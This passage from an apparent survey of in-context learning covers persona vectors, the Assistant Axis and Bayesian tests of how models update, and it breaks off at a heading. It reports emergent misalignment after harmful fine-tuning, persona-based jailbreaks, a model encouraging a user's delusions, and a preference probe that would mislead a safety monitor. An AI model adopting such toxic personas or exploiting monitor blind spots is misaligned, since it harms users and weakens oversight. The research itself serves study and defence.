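*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in 18 open models, using artificial languages with exact rules. A model passed the test if it gave grammatical strings higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning generally did better on new strings from the same language, and the two methods did equally well on different languages. They gave strings similar probabilities when both had only partly learned the language, but these probabilities diverged as both improved. If the methods followed the same procedure, more data should not have made their probabilities diverge.

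*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tested what real gradient steps add to a model that already has the whole context. Updating the weights while the model read a document reduced the loss of models with ordinary softmax attention by 5 to 20%, and they outperformed full-context attention on the same text. In hybrid models that partly use linear attention, the gain was under 1%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the running state in these hybrids already does the adapting. The results fit von Oswald's construction, which depends on linear attention, and suggest that gradient descent can add a good deal to what ordinary attention does.

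### What a gradient step would do to a character

We can apply the regression formula to the ruthless character. Let xᵢ be the model's representation of a statement, and let yᵢ be 1 for Yes and −1 for No. The sum Σ yᵢxᵢ adds the statements the character accepts and subtracts the ones it rejects. Topics such as wallets and colleagues partly cancel out, which leaves the difference between selfish and kind statements. A new statement then scores above zero if it is selfish and below zero if it is kind. As with copying by meaning, this works only if earlier layers already represent selfishness.

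Each example also adds a similar amount to the score, so if the score feeds into the logits for Yes and No, this account predicts the same S-shaped curve as Bayesian inference.

An instruction such as "Acting as a burnt out employee" is harder to explain as a training step, because it contains no example inputs and outputs, so a gradient step would have no error to reduce. Shen and colleagues make a similar point about prompts like "Think step by step". The identity found by Dherin's team covers instructions, but only because it covers every possible prompt.

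The experiments in this section used regression, text classification, word pairs, artificial languages and the prediction of ordinary documents. None involved a persona or a genre. The closest evidence about personas is that prompts and training can both move a model along the same persona vectors, but this doesn't show that a prompt does so by anything like gradient descent.

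## The view that personas are directions in the model's activations

Adding a task vector to the residual stream can make a model produce antonyms, and adding other vectors can make it cruel, flattering or funny. On the persona-direction view, a prompt full of ruthless answers changes the model's character in much the same way, by shifting its activations.

### How to make a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the standard method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They used two small open models and seven traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. As Lambert describes it, the method needs only the name of a trait and a short description. For ruthlessness, it would go like this:

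1. A strong language model writes pairs of opposing instructions, such as "Put yourself first, whoever gets hurt" and "Consider everyone your choices affect".
2. The model under study answers the same questions under both instructions.
3. At a chosen layer, the researcher averages the residual stream over the tokens of each answer, and then over all the answers in each group.
4. The persona vector v is the average for the ruthless answers minus the average for the considerate ones.
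5. The researcher repeats this at other layers and keeps the vector that changes behaviour most when added to the stream.

Many researchers also have another model grade the answers, and discard those that don't show the intended trait.

The *projection* of a state a, a · v / ‖v‖, measures how far it lies along the direction. Suppose the stream had only two numbers, and the ruthless answers averaged (5, 2) and the considerate ones (1, 2). Then v is (4, 0), and a state of (3, 7) has a projection of 3. The 7 doesn't affect the projection because the two groups have the same average second number.

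Chen and colleagues found that the projection of the model's activations onto a persona direction, measured at the last token of the prompt, predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the answer. This suggests that the persona has at least partly changed before the model starts writing.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tried a similar measurement on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Another model wrote system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation), each asking for a trait at one of five levels. The requested level explained 73 to 90% of the variation in the projection for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 56 to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination.

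These figures compare the projection with the trait the prompt asked for, not the trait in the answer. A phrase like "extremely empathetic" could raise the projection even if the replies stayed cold. Karny and colleagues also chose the layer that best fitted these same prompts. Every prompt was an instruction. Marks and colleagues note that examples in a prompt can also shift persona vectors, but Karny's figures don't show how well the projection would work with examples. A list of ruthless answers, for instance, is a harder case because it never names its trait.

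Fine-tuning can shift a model's activations along the same directions. For instance, training may teach a model to add a constant vector to the residual stream at every token, which is equivalent to steering if that vector points along v. Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to predict and counteract such shifts. One of their methods, preventative steering, adds the unwanted trait's vector during training so that the weights don't have to change in that direction to fit the data.

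In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), fine-tuning on data that displayed a trait raised how often models showed that trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventative steering only partly suppressed the trait but kept answers coherent. Steering the original models away from a trait while they ran reduced its rate to below 6% with little loss of coherence, except for hallucination in Llama, where coherence fell to 40%.

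### The Assistant Axis

Chen's method finds one trait at a time. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped 275 roles, from "editor" and "gamer" to "ghost" and "hive", in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five instructions. Lu and colleagues then averaged the activations over the answers that a judge model accepted as in character.

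They then used *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that explains as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Although the stream has thousands of dimensions, between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variation among roles. On ordinary chat replies, however, the persona components explained only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations. The rest probably concerns the replies' topics and sentence structure.

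The first direction was very similar in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. The default assistant was very close to one extreme of this direction, but nearer the middle of the other directions. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the *Assistant Axis* as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over the roles.

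Steering along the axis changed how fully a model took on a role. When instructed to be an economist, Qwen normally still described itself as a language model, but when steered away from the Assistant end, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Stronger steering in that direction often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant end made models less likely to give harmful answers to prompts that assigned them a villainous role.

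The axis seems to come largely from pre-training. Lu and colleagues extracted it from chat models and used it to steer the matching base models. Given the opening "My job is to", the steered base models wrote more about supportive professions, such as therapists and consultants, and less about religious purposes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found usable persona vectors 0.22% of the way through OLMo-3-7B's pre-training. Vectors from these early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model.

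#### What moves a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues studied *persona drift*, a gradual departure from the default character, by having other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience caused drift, while requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant end.

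The latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved from the previous reply's. The position therefore seems to depend more on the latest message than on the previous position, although the message partly reflects the earlier conversation.

Coding sessions usually run longer than fifteen turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models in long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially, mostly in their tone and how they presented themselves. Compacting the conversation, which shortens the stored context, didn't reliably reset the drift.

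Drift away from the Assistant end can lead to harmful answers, but distance alone doesn't determine how often they occur. In Qwen, the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the Assistant end, yet the model gave harmful answers more often as the demon. Across roles, the projection after one turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn.

Lu and colleagues also tried limiting movement along the axis. Their method, *activation capping*, acts only when the projection falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 5 and the projection falls to 3, it adds enough of the axis to bring the projection back to 5. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the benefit may be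 smaller elsewhere. The capped models also did better in separate case studies. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's growing delusions about AI consciousness, but with capping it answered more cautiously.

### The toxic persona feature

Chen's and Lu's methods start with a list of traits or roles. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues instead started with a change in behaviour and looked for directions that could explain it (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code or bad advice.

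Wang and colleagues' main tool was a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of directions, called *features*, using only a few at a time. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text, which gave them 2.1 million features. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active after fine-tuning, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

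Wang and colleagues named one feature the "toxic persona" feature. In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chat logs it was strongly active on jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions made them less misaligned. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the standard test found any misalignment.

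Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did. Different training sets also activated different mixtures of features, so calling the change "evil" oversimplifies it.

Later work found similar features in other models. Vetter and colleagues steered four open models with single features and raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a counterpart for the default character, an "assistant persona" feature whose activity fell more than any other feature's in misaligned models. Adding it back reduced their misalignment score to below 1%.

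Most of this evidence is about changes to the model's weights, but the jailbreak result connects it to mode switching, because a prompt that assigns the model a character can activate the same feature that harmful training activates.

### Character as a position

The strongest version of this view is that a model switches modes by moving through a space of traits. On this view, someone who knows the right directions can measure the model's position before it replies, predict its character, and change that character by adding a vector. They don't need to list hypotheses about who is speaking or calculate how strongly each answer supports them.

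Persona directions would explain some cases that are difficult for the other accounts. An instruction to act as a burnt-out employee contains no behaviour to copy, but it can still move the activations. Ruthless Yes and No answers could make a later note to a colleague threatening, because the same direction affects everything the model writes. A meaningless trigger string could push the activations towards compliance even though it gives little evidence about anyone's character.

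The claim is also easy to test. If a persona still appears when researchers prevent movement along a direction, that direction doesn't fully account for the persona. Lu and colleagues reported such a case, in which a prompt told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. With capping along the axis, Qwen still took on the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. The axis affected what kind of broker Qwen played, but capping didn't remove all of the instruction's effect.

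### What a position doesn't explain

A model's position along a persona direction doesn't show how the context moved it there. In the ruthless-character test, the network must first identify the trait from how statements and answers are paired, and a persona vector measures only the result. The same projection could come from copying by meaning, from something like a gradient step, or from a comparison of hypotheses.

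Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report a small experiment on part of this process. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it gradually came to present itself as conscious. They then shifted the attention keys and values stored for its earlier replies by about 15% along the Assistant Axis, without changing the text. When they asked "who are you?", the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten, while the edited model called itself a language model every time.

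The persona in a new reply therefore seems to come partly from activations stored during earlier replies, which attention carries forward. Beckmann and Butlin call this result preliminary, and it doesn't explain how the persona arose in the first of those replies.

Their other experiment suggests that a projection's meaning depends on whose words the model is processing. Capping the activations during the model's replies hardly changed the projection during the user's messages. Beckmann and Butlin think the axis describes the user during those messages.

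Using persona vectors to explain mode switching is also partly circular. To find the direction for ruthlessness, a researcher tells the model to be ruthless and relies on it following the instruction. But how an instruction can change a model's character is one of the things that needs explaining.

The method builds each vector from answers that show a trait and answers that don't, so it can't find a trait that a model is unable to display. Moskvoretskii and colleagues couldn't extract vectors from the earliest checkpoints, which either wrote incoherently or failed to show the trait. Humour barely emerged by the end of pre-training. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) builds vectors for 53 traits in the same way.

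Sparse autoencoders reduce this problem because they learn directions before anyone names a trait. But a feature that can change a persona isn't necessarily a feature the model normally uses to maintain it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports features that were almost inactive while a model acted as the Assistant, yet steering them could still move the model between the Assistant and a role. The paper uses its own version of the Assistant Axis as a measuring scale and doesn't treat it as the only direction for the Assistant persona.

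### Directions that overlap or bend

Some persona vectors behave much like sliders. Lambert describes work by Feng and colleagues on ten vectors for the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions. For nine of the ten, personality scores rose or fell almost linearly with steering strength. Vectors for different dimensions were also nearly independent.

Other traits are harder to separate. Chen's vectors shifted together during fine-tuning, and *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* suggests that persona vectors may be partly entangled with the tendency to refuse requests. According to *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), steering becomes less effective and less coherent as researchers combine more traits, and vectors made for one kind of task don't transfer reliably to others. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a model's rhetoric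 diverged from its strategy, so a vector for ruthlessness might make a model sound ruthless without making it act that way.

The path between two personas may also be curved. *PersonaManifold* (2026) describes steering a model in a straight line from a paediatrician who avoids conflict to a confrontational trial lawyer. Asked how to respond to a colleague's public criticism, the model wrote at the halfway point that it would "both appreciate and challenge the criticism". This pair was among the 10% that departed most from a straight line, so straight-line steering should work better for most pairs.

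The example still shows how a position can differ from a posterior. A model that gave each character a probability of one half would answer like the paediatrician about half the time and like the lawyer otherwise. The halfway position instead produced a hedging answer that suited neither character.

### Directions whose meaning depends on the persona

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) studied a direction for what a model prefers to do. The researchers had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between two tasks at a time, then trained a linear probe to predict how strongly the model favoured each task. In Gemma, they added the probe's direction, the *preference vector*, to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. Over the range of strengths they report, the probability of choosing the first task rose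 from about 1% to 99%.

The probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones when Gemma acted as the Assistant, but 1.15 points above them when it played an evil persona. A separate text-encoding model showed no such reversal on the same conversations, so their wording alone probably doesn't explain it. The direction seems to represent what the current character likes. On open-ended prompts, steering along it could make the evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian, but it didn't make the Assistant measurably more evil.

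The preference vector transferred only partly between personas. The evil persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, but at 0.24 with the predictions of the probe trained on the Assistant. Different personas apparently share some of the network's mechanisms for preferences. Something else in the activations must then specify whose preferences they are. A monitor that treated a high probe score as a sign of good intentions would therefore misjudge the evil persona.

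A long conversation can cause a similar reversal. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information on the factual side of a direction at the start can move to the non-factual side by the end. Information relevant to the conversation moved this way, while generic facts generally stayed where they were. The paper suggests that the model may be playing a role that the conversation cues.

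Training seems to disturb these directions less than one might expect. The earliest vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted still steered the same traits as the final ones, although the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.3. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues found that the arrangement of personality traits stayed highly stable when fine-tuning made aligned models harmful. A vector that works before and after training may still mean something different when the model takes on another character.

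### Whether persona space has stable regions

If traits vary smoothly, no natural boundary separates a blunt assistant from a ruthless one. Beckmann and Butlin propose that persona space also contains *basins of attraction*, regions that a model tends to enter and stay in. They see partial evidence for three: the Assistant, an evil persona and one that claims to be conscious. For example, they cite work in which models trained on bad medical advice and models trained on risky advice about extreme sports became misaligned in very similar directions. They also cite work in which a model was hard to steer back once a conversation had made it evil.

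Lu and colleagues' results are mixed on whether these regions hold a model in place. In the insider-trading conversation without capping, ordinary requests for explanations eventually brought Qwen back to the Assistant's usual range. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the trials. This looks like a pull back towards a stable region. But they also found that the latest message mattered more than the model's previous position, which would be surprising if the regions held it firmly.

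Some of the apparent evidence for basins is about things other than personas. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes regions for different languages, the largest for English. In *Identity as Attractor* (2026), paraphrases of a text describing an AI agent's identity produced tightly clustered activations. Paraphrases of other texts also clustered, though less tightly, so the shared meaning of the paraphrases may explain much of the clustering.

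The evil region may not be a coherent character either. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that models trained on insecure code gave ratings close to the top of the scale, while models role-playing toxic characters gave more structured answers. The paper interprets this difference as a breakdown in the insecure-code models' ability to represent personas.

Stable regions could also explain a sudden switch to the ruthless character. The examples might move the activations steadily until they left the Assistant's region, and the model would then settle into another. The S-shaped curve would then reflect the shape of persona space rather than the log odds of two hypotheses. Researchers could test this by steering a model to several points between the two characters, removing the steering vector, and checking whether later replies move towards one character or stay in between.

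## Whether models update on context as probability theory requires

The five explanations predict different results when someone changes a prompt in a controlled way. In the table, "open" means an explanation is compatible with more than one result.

| Change to the prompt | Latent inference | Copying | Task vector | Gradient step | Persona direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples reordered | No effect if the model assumes that order is irrelevant | Open; attention may favour recent examples | Open | No effect for one step on the whole set; some effect for one example at a time | Open |
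| Examples repeated | More certainty if the repeats are new evidence, little change if they are duplicates | A stronger push that levels off | Open; a single best guess need not change | A larger change if errors add up, none if they are averaged | Open |
| Self-generated samples added | No change on average | No change if the model copies in proportion, drift if it favours the commoner answer | Open | No change on average if each step starts from the current forecast | Open |
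| Task never seen in training | The nearest known task, or a mixture of known tasks | Success if matching and copying are enough | Open; failure if vectors only select known tasks | Some success if earlier layers represent what matters | Open |
| Steering combined with examples | Effects add up in log odds if the vector acts on the belief | Open | The vectors combine or compete | Open | Both move the model along one direction |
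| Traits the prompt never showed | They appear if they usually go with the traits shown | They don't appear unless heads match abstract features | Open | Open | They appear if the direction affects everything the model writes |

Many cells are open because the mechanistic explanations describe how a network stores or moves information, but not how much weight each example gets. The latent-inference account is much more specific about reordering, repetition and self-generated samples because probability theory limits how a consistent forecaster can respond to them, with coin flips as the simplest case.

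### What a Bayesian must do with coin flips

Suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown probability of landing heads, and a forecaster begins by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k heads in n flips, Bayes' rule gives the next flip this probability of heads:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The forecaster gives the sequence heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and tails, heads, heads a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. The flips are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability depends on the number of heads and tails but not on their order. The forecast probability of heads on the fourth flip is therefore 3/5 after either sequence.

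A forecaster has the *martingale property* if generating data from its own forecast, and then treating that data as real, leaves the forecast unchanged on average. Suppose it forecasts heads with probability 0.6 and generates a fourth flip from that forecast. The next forecast rises to 4/6 if the flip is heads, which has probability 0.6, and falls to 3/6 if it is tails, which has probability 0.4. The average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6. The average forecast remains 0.6 after any number of invented flips.

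This follows from exchangeability. If the order of the flips doesn't matter, the fourth and fifth must have the same probability of heads given the first three. The fifth flip's probability is also the average of its probabilities after a fourth flip of heads and after one of tails, weighted by how likely each is. Intuitively, an invented flip contains no information about the coin.

Baker and colleagues use a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti that goes in the opposite direction. If a forecaster's probabilities for an endless sequence of flips are exchangeable, those probabilities must be a weighted mixture over coins with different fixed chances of heads. The forecasts then match a Bayesian's, however they are calculated.

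The martingale property is a weaker test, and simple copying can pass it. After two heads and a tail, a rule that forecasts the proportion of heads so far gives heads a probability of 2/3. If the next flip is drawn from that forecast, the new forecast is 3/4 after heads or 1/2 after tails, and the average weighted by their probabilities is still 2/3. A rule that squares the two counts first exaggerates the majority. It gives 4/5, and its next forecast averages 0.82. Over many flips drawn this way, its forecast drifts towards 0 or 1. Failing the test is therefore evidence against Bayesian inference on exchangeable data, but passing it isn't evidence against copying.

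### Forecasts after self-generated samples

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives the example of a drug trial with 100 patients. The company has results for half of them and uses a language model to generate the rest. The generated results are not new evidence, so under probability theory they should not change, on average, the model's forecast for another patient. Falck and colleagues call such a change an introspective hallucination.

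Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Each prompt contained coin flips, numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, or short texts recording whether each patient had a symptom and a disease. Each model then continued the data many times. The researchers checked whether the average generated value and the relation between earlier and later values stayed constant along the continuation. They compared the results with the range that an exact Bayesian forecaster would produce.

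After 50 flips, continuations of 25 flips mostly fell within this range, although GPT-4's fell outside it when the probability of heads was 0.3 or 0.5. Continuations of 100 flips deviated more often. On Gaussian data with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated even in fairly short continuations, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the patient texts.

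Falck and colleagues also tested the models' uncertainty by estimating the coin's probability of heads from each continuation and measuring how widely the estimates varied. For a Bayesian, four times as much data should roughly halve this spread. The spread shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had little data. Mistral 7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

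Falck and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis of Bayesian in-context learning is false. Their results rule out exact Bayesian inference that treats the data as exchangeable, for these models. The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence than they seem, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 22% chance of at least one error in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Accumulated errors explain the failures on Gaussian data less convincingly.

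The models are also old, from 2020 to 2023. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The model answered the same question repeatedly, with its own earlier answers in the context. Its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the context with five answers from separate, ordinary runs largely removed the drift, and fine-tuning also reduced it.

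Drift that occurs only at the start is a milder failure than drift that never stops, but an exact Bayesian wouldn't drift at all. Kim and colleagues also point out that the martingale property requires more than a stable average.

Another possible failure is that a model copies its context instead of generating new samples. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write 16 simulated flips after reading a record of real ones. Qwen3-8B repeated the first 16 flips of the record in 217 of 240 attempts, Gemma-3-12B in all 240, and Llama-3.1-8B in only 20. Independent samples would almost never match those 16 flips exactly, so the copying account gives the better prediction here.

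The same requirement applies to models that reason before answering. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether a model's opinion before it reasons predicts how that opinion will change. It shouldn't, because the possible changes in a well-calibrated forecaster's opinion, weighted by their probability, average to zero. A model that tends to become surer of what it already believed fails the test.

### How much order sensitivity costs

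Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that transformers fail the exact tests and ask how much worse this makes their forecasts. They measure this in *code length*, which is a model's total loss over a sequence, in bits. A forecast of 0.5 for a coin flip adds 1 bit whichever way the coin lands. On data that fit the Bayesian forecaster's assumptions, a model's code length exceeds the Bayesian's, on average, by the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the Bayesian's forecasts and the model's.

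Suppose that after two heads and a tail, a model forecasts heads with probability 0.56 if the tail came last and 0.67 if it came first. The Bayesian forecast is 0.6 either way. Averaged over the two orders, the model's expected log loss is about 0.0101 bits higher than that of the Bayesian forecast. Averaging the model's two forecasts gives 0.615, which reduces the excess to 0.0007 bits. Nearly all of the excess therefore comes from the model's sensitivity to order, but it is tiny compared with the Bayesian forecast's own expected loss of 0.97 bits.

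Chlon and colleagues prove that the excess loss always equals the loss of the order-averaged forecast plus a non-negative penalty for using a single order.

After 256 binary symbols, the excess cost was 0.020 bits per symbol for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for Qwen2.5-14B. With four possible symbols it was 0.039 and 0.022. (The experiment mixed 1% of a uniform forecast into each model's probabilities, which prevents infinite penalties.)

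#### A comparison with simple proportions

A model's forecasts can be close to Bayesian ones without any inference, so Chlon and colleagues also compared them with a *plug-in* estimate, which uses the proportion of each symbol so far as the forecast. After four binary symbols, Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts, averaged over orderings of the symbols, were 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the plug-in estimate. The difference fell to 0.007 bits after 16 symbols and was gone by 256, when the Bayesian and plug-in forecasts are nearly identical.

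Much of the early difference arises because the plug-in estimate gives no probability to a symbol that hasn't appeared yet. After adding one to each count to fix this, the model's forecasts were about equally close to both references. But a Bayesian with a uniform prior also adds one to each count, as in the formula for the coin. The comparison shows that the model smooths its estimates rather than using raw proportions. A head that copied earlier symbols but also gave some weight to a default could do the same.

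Linear regression provides a better test. A single best-fitting line can give the same central prediction as Bayesian inference, but Bayesian inference also gives a wider forecast where the line is more uncertain. With four examples, Qwen2.5-7B's forecast for the next digit was 0.77 bits from the Bayesian forecast and 1.43 bits from the single-line forecast. The match was far from exact, but the width of the model's forecasts partly followed the Bayesian width, with a correlation of 0.57 that a point estimate alone wouldn't produce.

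#### Where the sensitivity comes from

Chlon and colleagues trace order sensitivity to *positional encoding*, the signal that marks each token's position in a transformer's input. They kept Qwen2.5-7B's weights and the words of the prompt the same, but restarted the position numbers at each example. This reduced the variation between example orders about 21-fold but made the forecasts slightly worse. In a second task, where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the average loss from 0.12 to 0.66, because the task required identifying which example came first.

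They also trained small transformers from scratch. Order made no measurable difference without positional encoding, while four common encodings produced small order effects. However, the researchers designed these networks so that only the encoding could reveal the order.

Another possible source of order effects is that each position in a language model can attend only to earlier ones, so the model processes the second example in light of the first but not the first in light of the second. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) reports that models with this restriction are more sensitive to order than models that don't apply it among the examples, and suggests that the restriction is the reason. Positional encoding is clearly an important source of order effects, but probably not the only one.

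#### What "Bayesian in expectation" concedes

The phrase does not imply that each individual forecast is a posterior average. A user supplies the examples in one order and gets one forecast, which may differ noticeably from the average over orders. A short average code length on typical data is also weak evidence about how the model handles unusual prompts. And since code length depends only on outputs, many different mechanisms could produce a short one.

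How much averaging over orders reduces the loss also depends on the task. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, averaging over 16 orders of the examples reduced Qwen2.5-7B's loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212. When the prompt contained between 3 and 60 separate pieces of evidence for a factual answer, averaging reduced the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B.

### When order should matter

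Natural text isn't exchangeable, meaning that the order of its parts affects how probable it is. A story in which a kind character turns ruthless should continue differently from one in which a ruthless character reforms, even if both contain the same scenes. In a conversation, a user's correction should override the earlier request. It is therefore reasonable for a model trained on natural text to treat recent lines as better evidence about what comes next. A Bayesian whose hypotheses included sources that change over time would do the same.

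Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found something like this in small open models. They showed the models 100 flips of a coin whose probability of heads changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating fitted the forecasts less well than a version with a discount factor γ:

heads count = γ × old heads count + 1 if the new flip is heads
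tails count = γ × old tails count + 1 if the new flip is tails

The forecast is the heads count divided by the sum of the heads and tails counts. When γ is 1, this is ordinary updating, and when γ is lower, old flips gradually lose influence. If both counts start at 1 and γ is 0.8, the forecast is 0.56 after heads, heads, tails and 0.67 after tails, heads, heads, as in the code-length example above.

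Discounting earlier flips was sensible for this coin because its probability of heads had changed. The models also favoured heads before seeing any flips, and Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the departures from Bayes' rule to these poor priors.

Li and colleagues found effects that are harder to justify. They gave models a record of 64 coin flips and then 16 more, which the prompt described as new observations of the same coin. Putting the new flips on a separate line gives little reason to think that the coin has changed, but it made the models respond much more to them. The study measured how much the forecast responded to the proportion of heads among the new flips, on a scale where a Bayesian's response would be 0.20. Llama-3.1-8B's response was 0.36 with the new flips on a separate line and 0.00 with the same flips continuing the original line. The two figures were 0.71 and 0.08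 for Qwen3-8B, and 0.76 and 0.18 for Qwen3.8-27B.

Earlier evidence can also count for more than later evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 experimental results bearing on a biological hypothesis, such as whether a drug reduces a gene's activity. Rearranging the results changed the final probability the models gave the hypothesis, and the first results had extra influence. In one fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B, this bias was about as large as a change in probability from 50% to 56%. Letting models reason before answering reduced the bias by roughly half that amount.

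The direction of the order effect depends on the task, and the effect is large enough to matter in practice. *Order Matters* (2025) found that choosing different examples for a prompt made results vary only about 14% more than reordering the same examples did. Larger models were generally somewhat more stable, but GPT-5-nano was the most sensitive.

As Shen and colleagues argued, order effects are direct evidence against the account that treats learning from context as one gradient step on the whole set of examples. They are evidence against latent inference only when the model should treat the order as arbitrary. This seems to apply to the ruthless-character test, because a stable character answered every question and the researchers shuffled the examples at random.

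### Whether more capable models are more coherent

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models' updates are consistent with their own probabilities, rather than with an outside standard. For example, it measures the probability a model assigns to "I prefer reading social observers" when the speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen, and when it is Shakespeare. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of these two probabilities determines how much the odds between the two authors should change when the sentence appears in the prompt. The paper compares this with how much the odds actually changed.

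The correlation between the changes probability theory requires and the models' actual changes rose from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 in Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters. This coherence score had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size and also rose with scores on several tests of ability. All the changes were too small, though. In Llama 3.1 8B, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 4 multiplied them by about 1.9 on average. The experiment included no chat models and no models with more than 14 billion parameters.

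*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed 100 coin flips, one at a time, to seven chat models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models' forecasts usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with different biases. But smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, and larger ones often overshot towards 0 or 1.

In a second task, the models saw a person's ratings of 50 films, with the titles removed, and had to identify which of four types of viewer the person was. Larger models identified the type better, but their forecasts for a new film didn't reliably improve correspondingly. The latent-inference account requires a model both to infer the type of viewer and to use it in its forecasts.

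In experiments on biological evidence, Igoe and colleagues found that every model overreacted, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. Without reasoning, Qwen3-30B changed its probabilities about eight times as much as the outcomes justified. These results don't necessarily contradict the finding by Imran's team that models change their probabilities too little, because Imran's team measured the probabilities of words against the model's own likelihoods, while Igoe's team measured stated probabilities against real results.

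Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, ran a more realistic test of order using evidence from historical London trials. They presented the same evidence with the prosecution's strongest points either first or last. Models were partly insensitive to this change. The beliefs of large models correlated moderately with approximate Bayesian calculations, and small models did worse.

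Training can bring models closer to Bayesian behaviour. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that had to infer a traveller's preferences from earlier flight choices. Before this fine-tuning, Gemma-2 9B agreed with an exact Bayesian about a third of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement was 84% for a version trained on the Bayesian's recommendations and 69% for one trained on the traveller's actual choices. Shuffling the earlier choices made no significant difference to either trained version, so an ordinary transformer can learn to largely ignore order, even with positional encoding.

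Taken together, these studies suggest that capability improves the direction of updates more reliably than their size.

### Equal forecasts, unequal evidence

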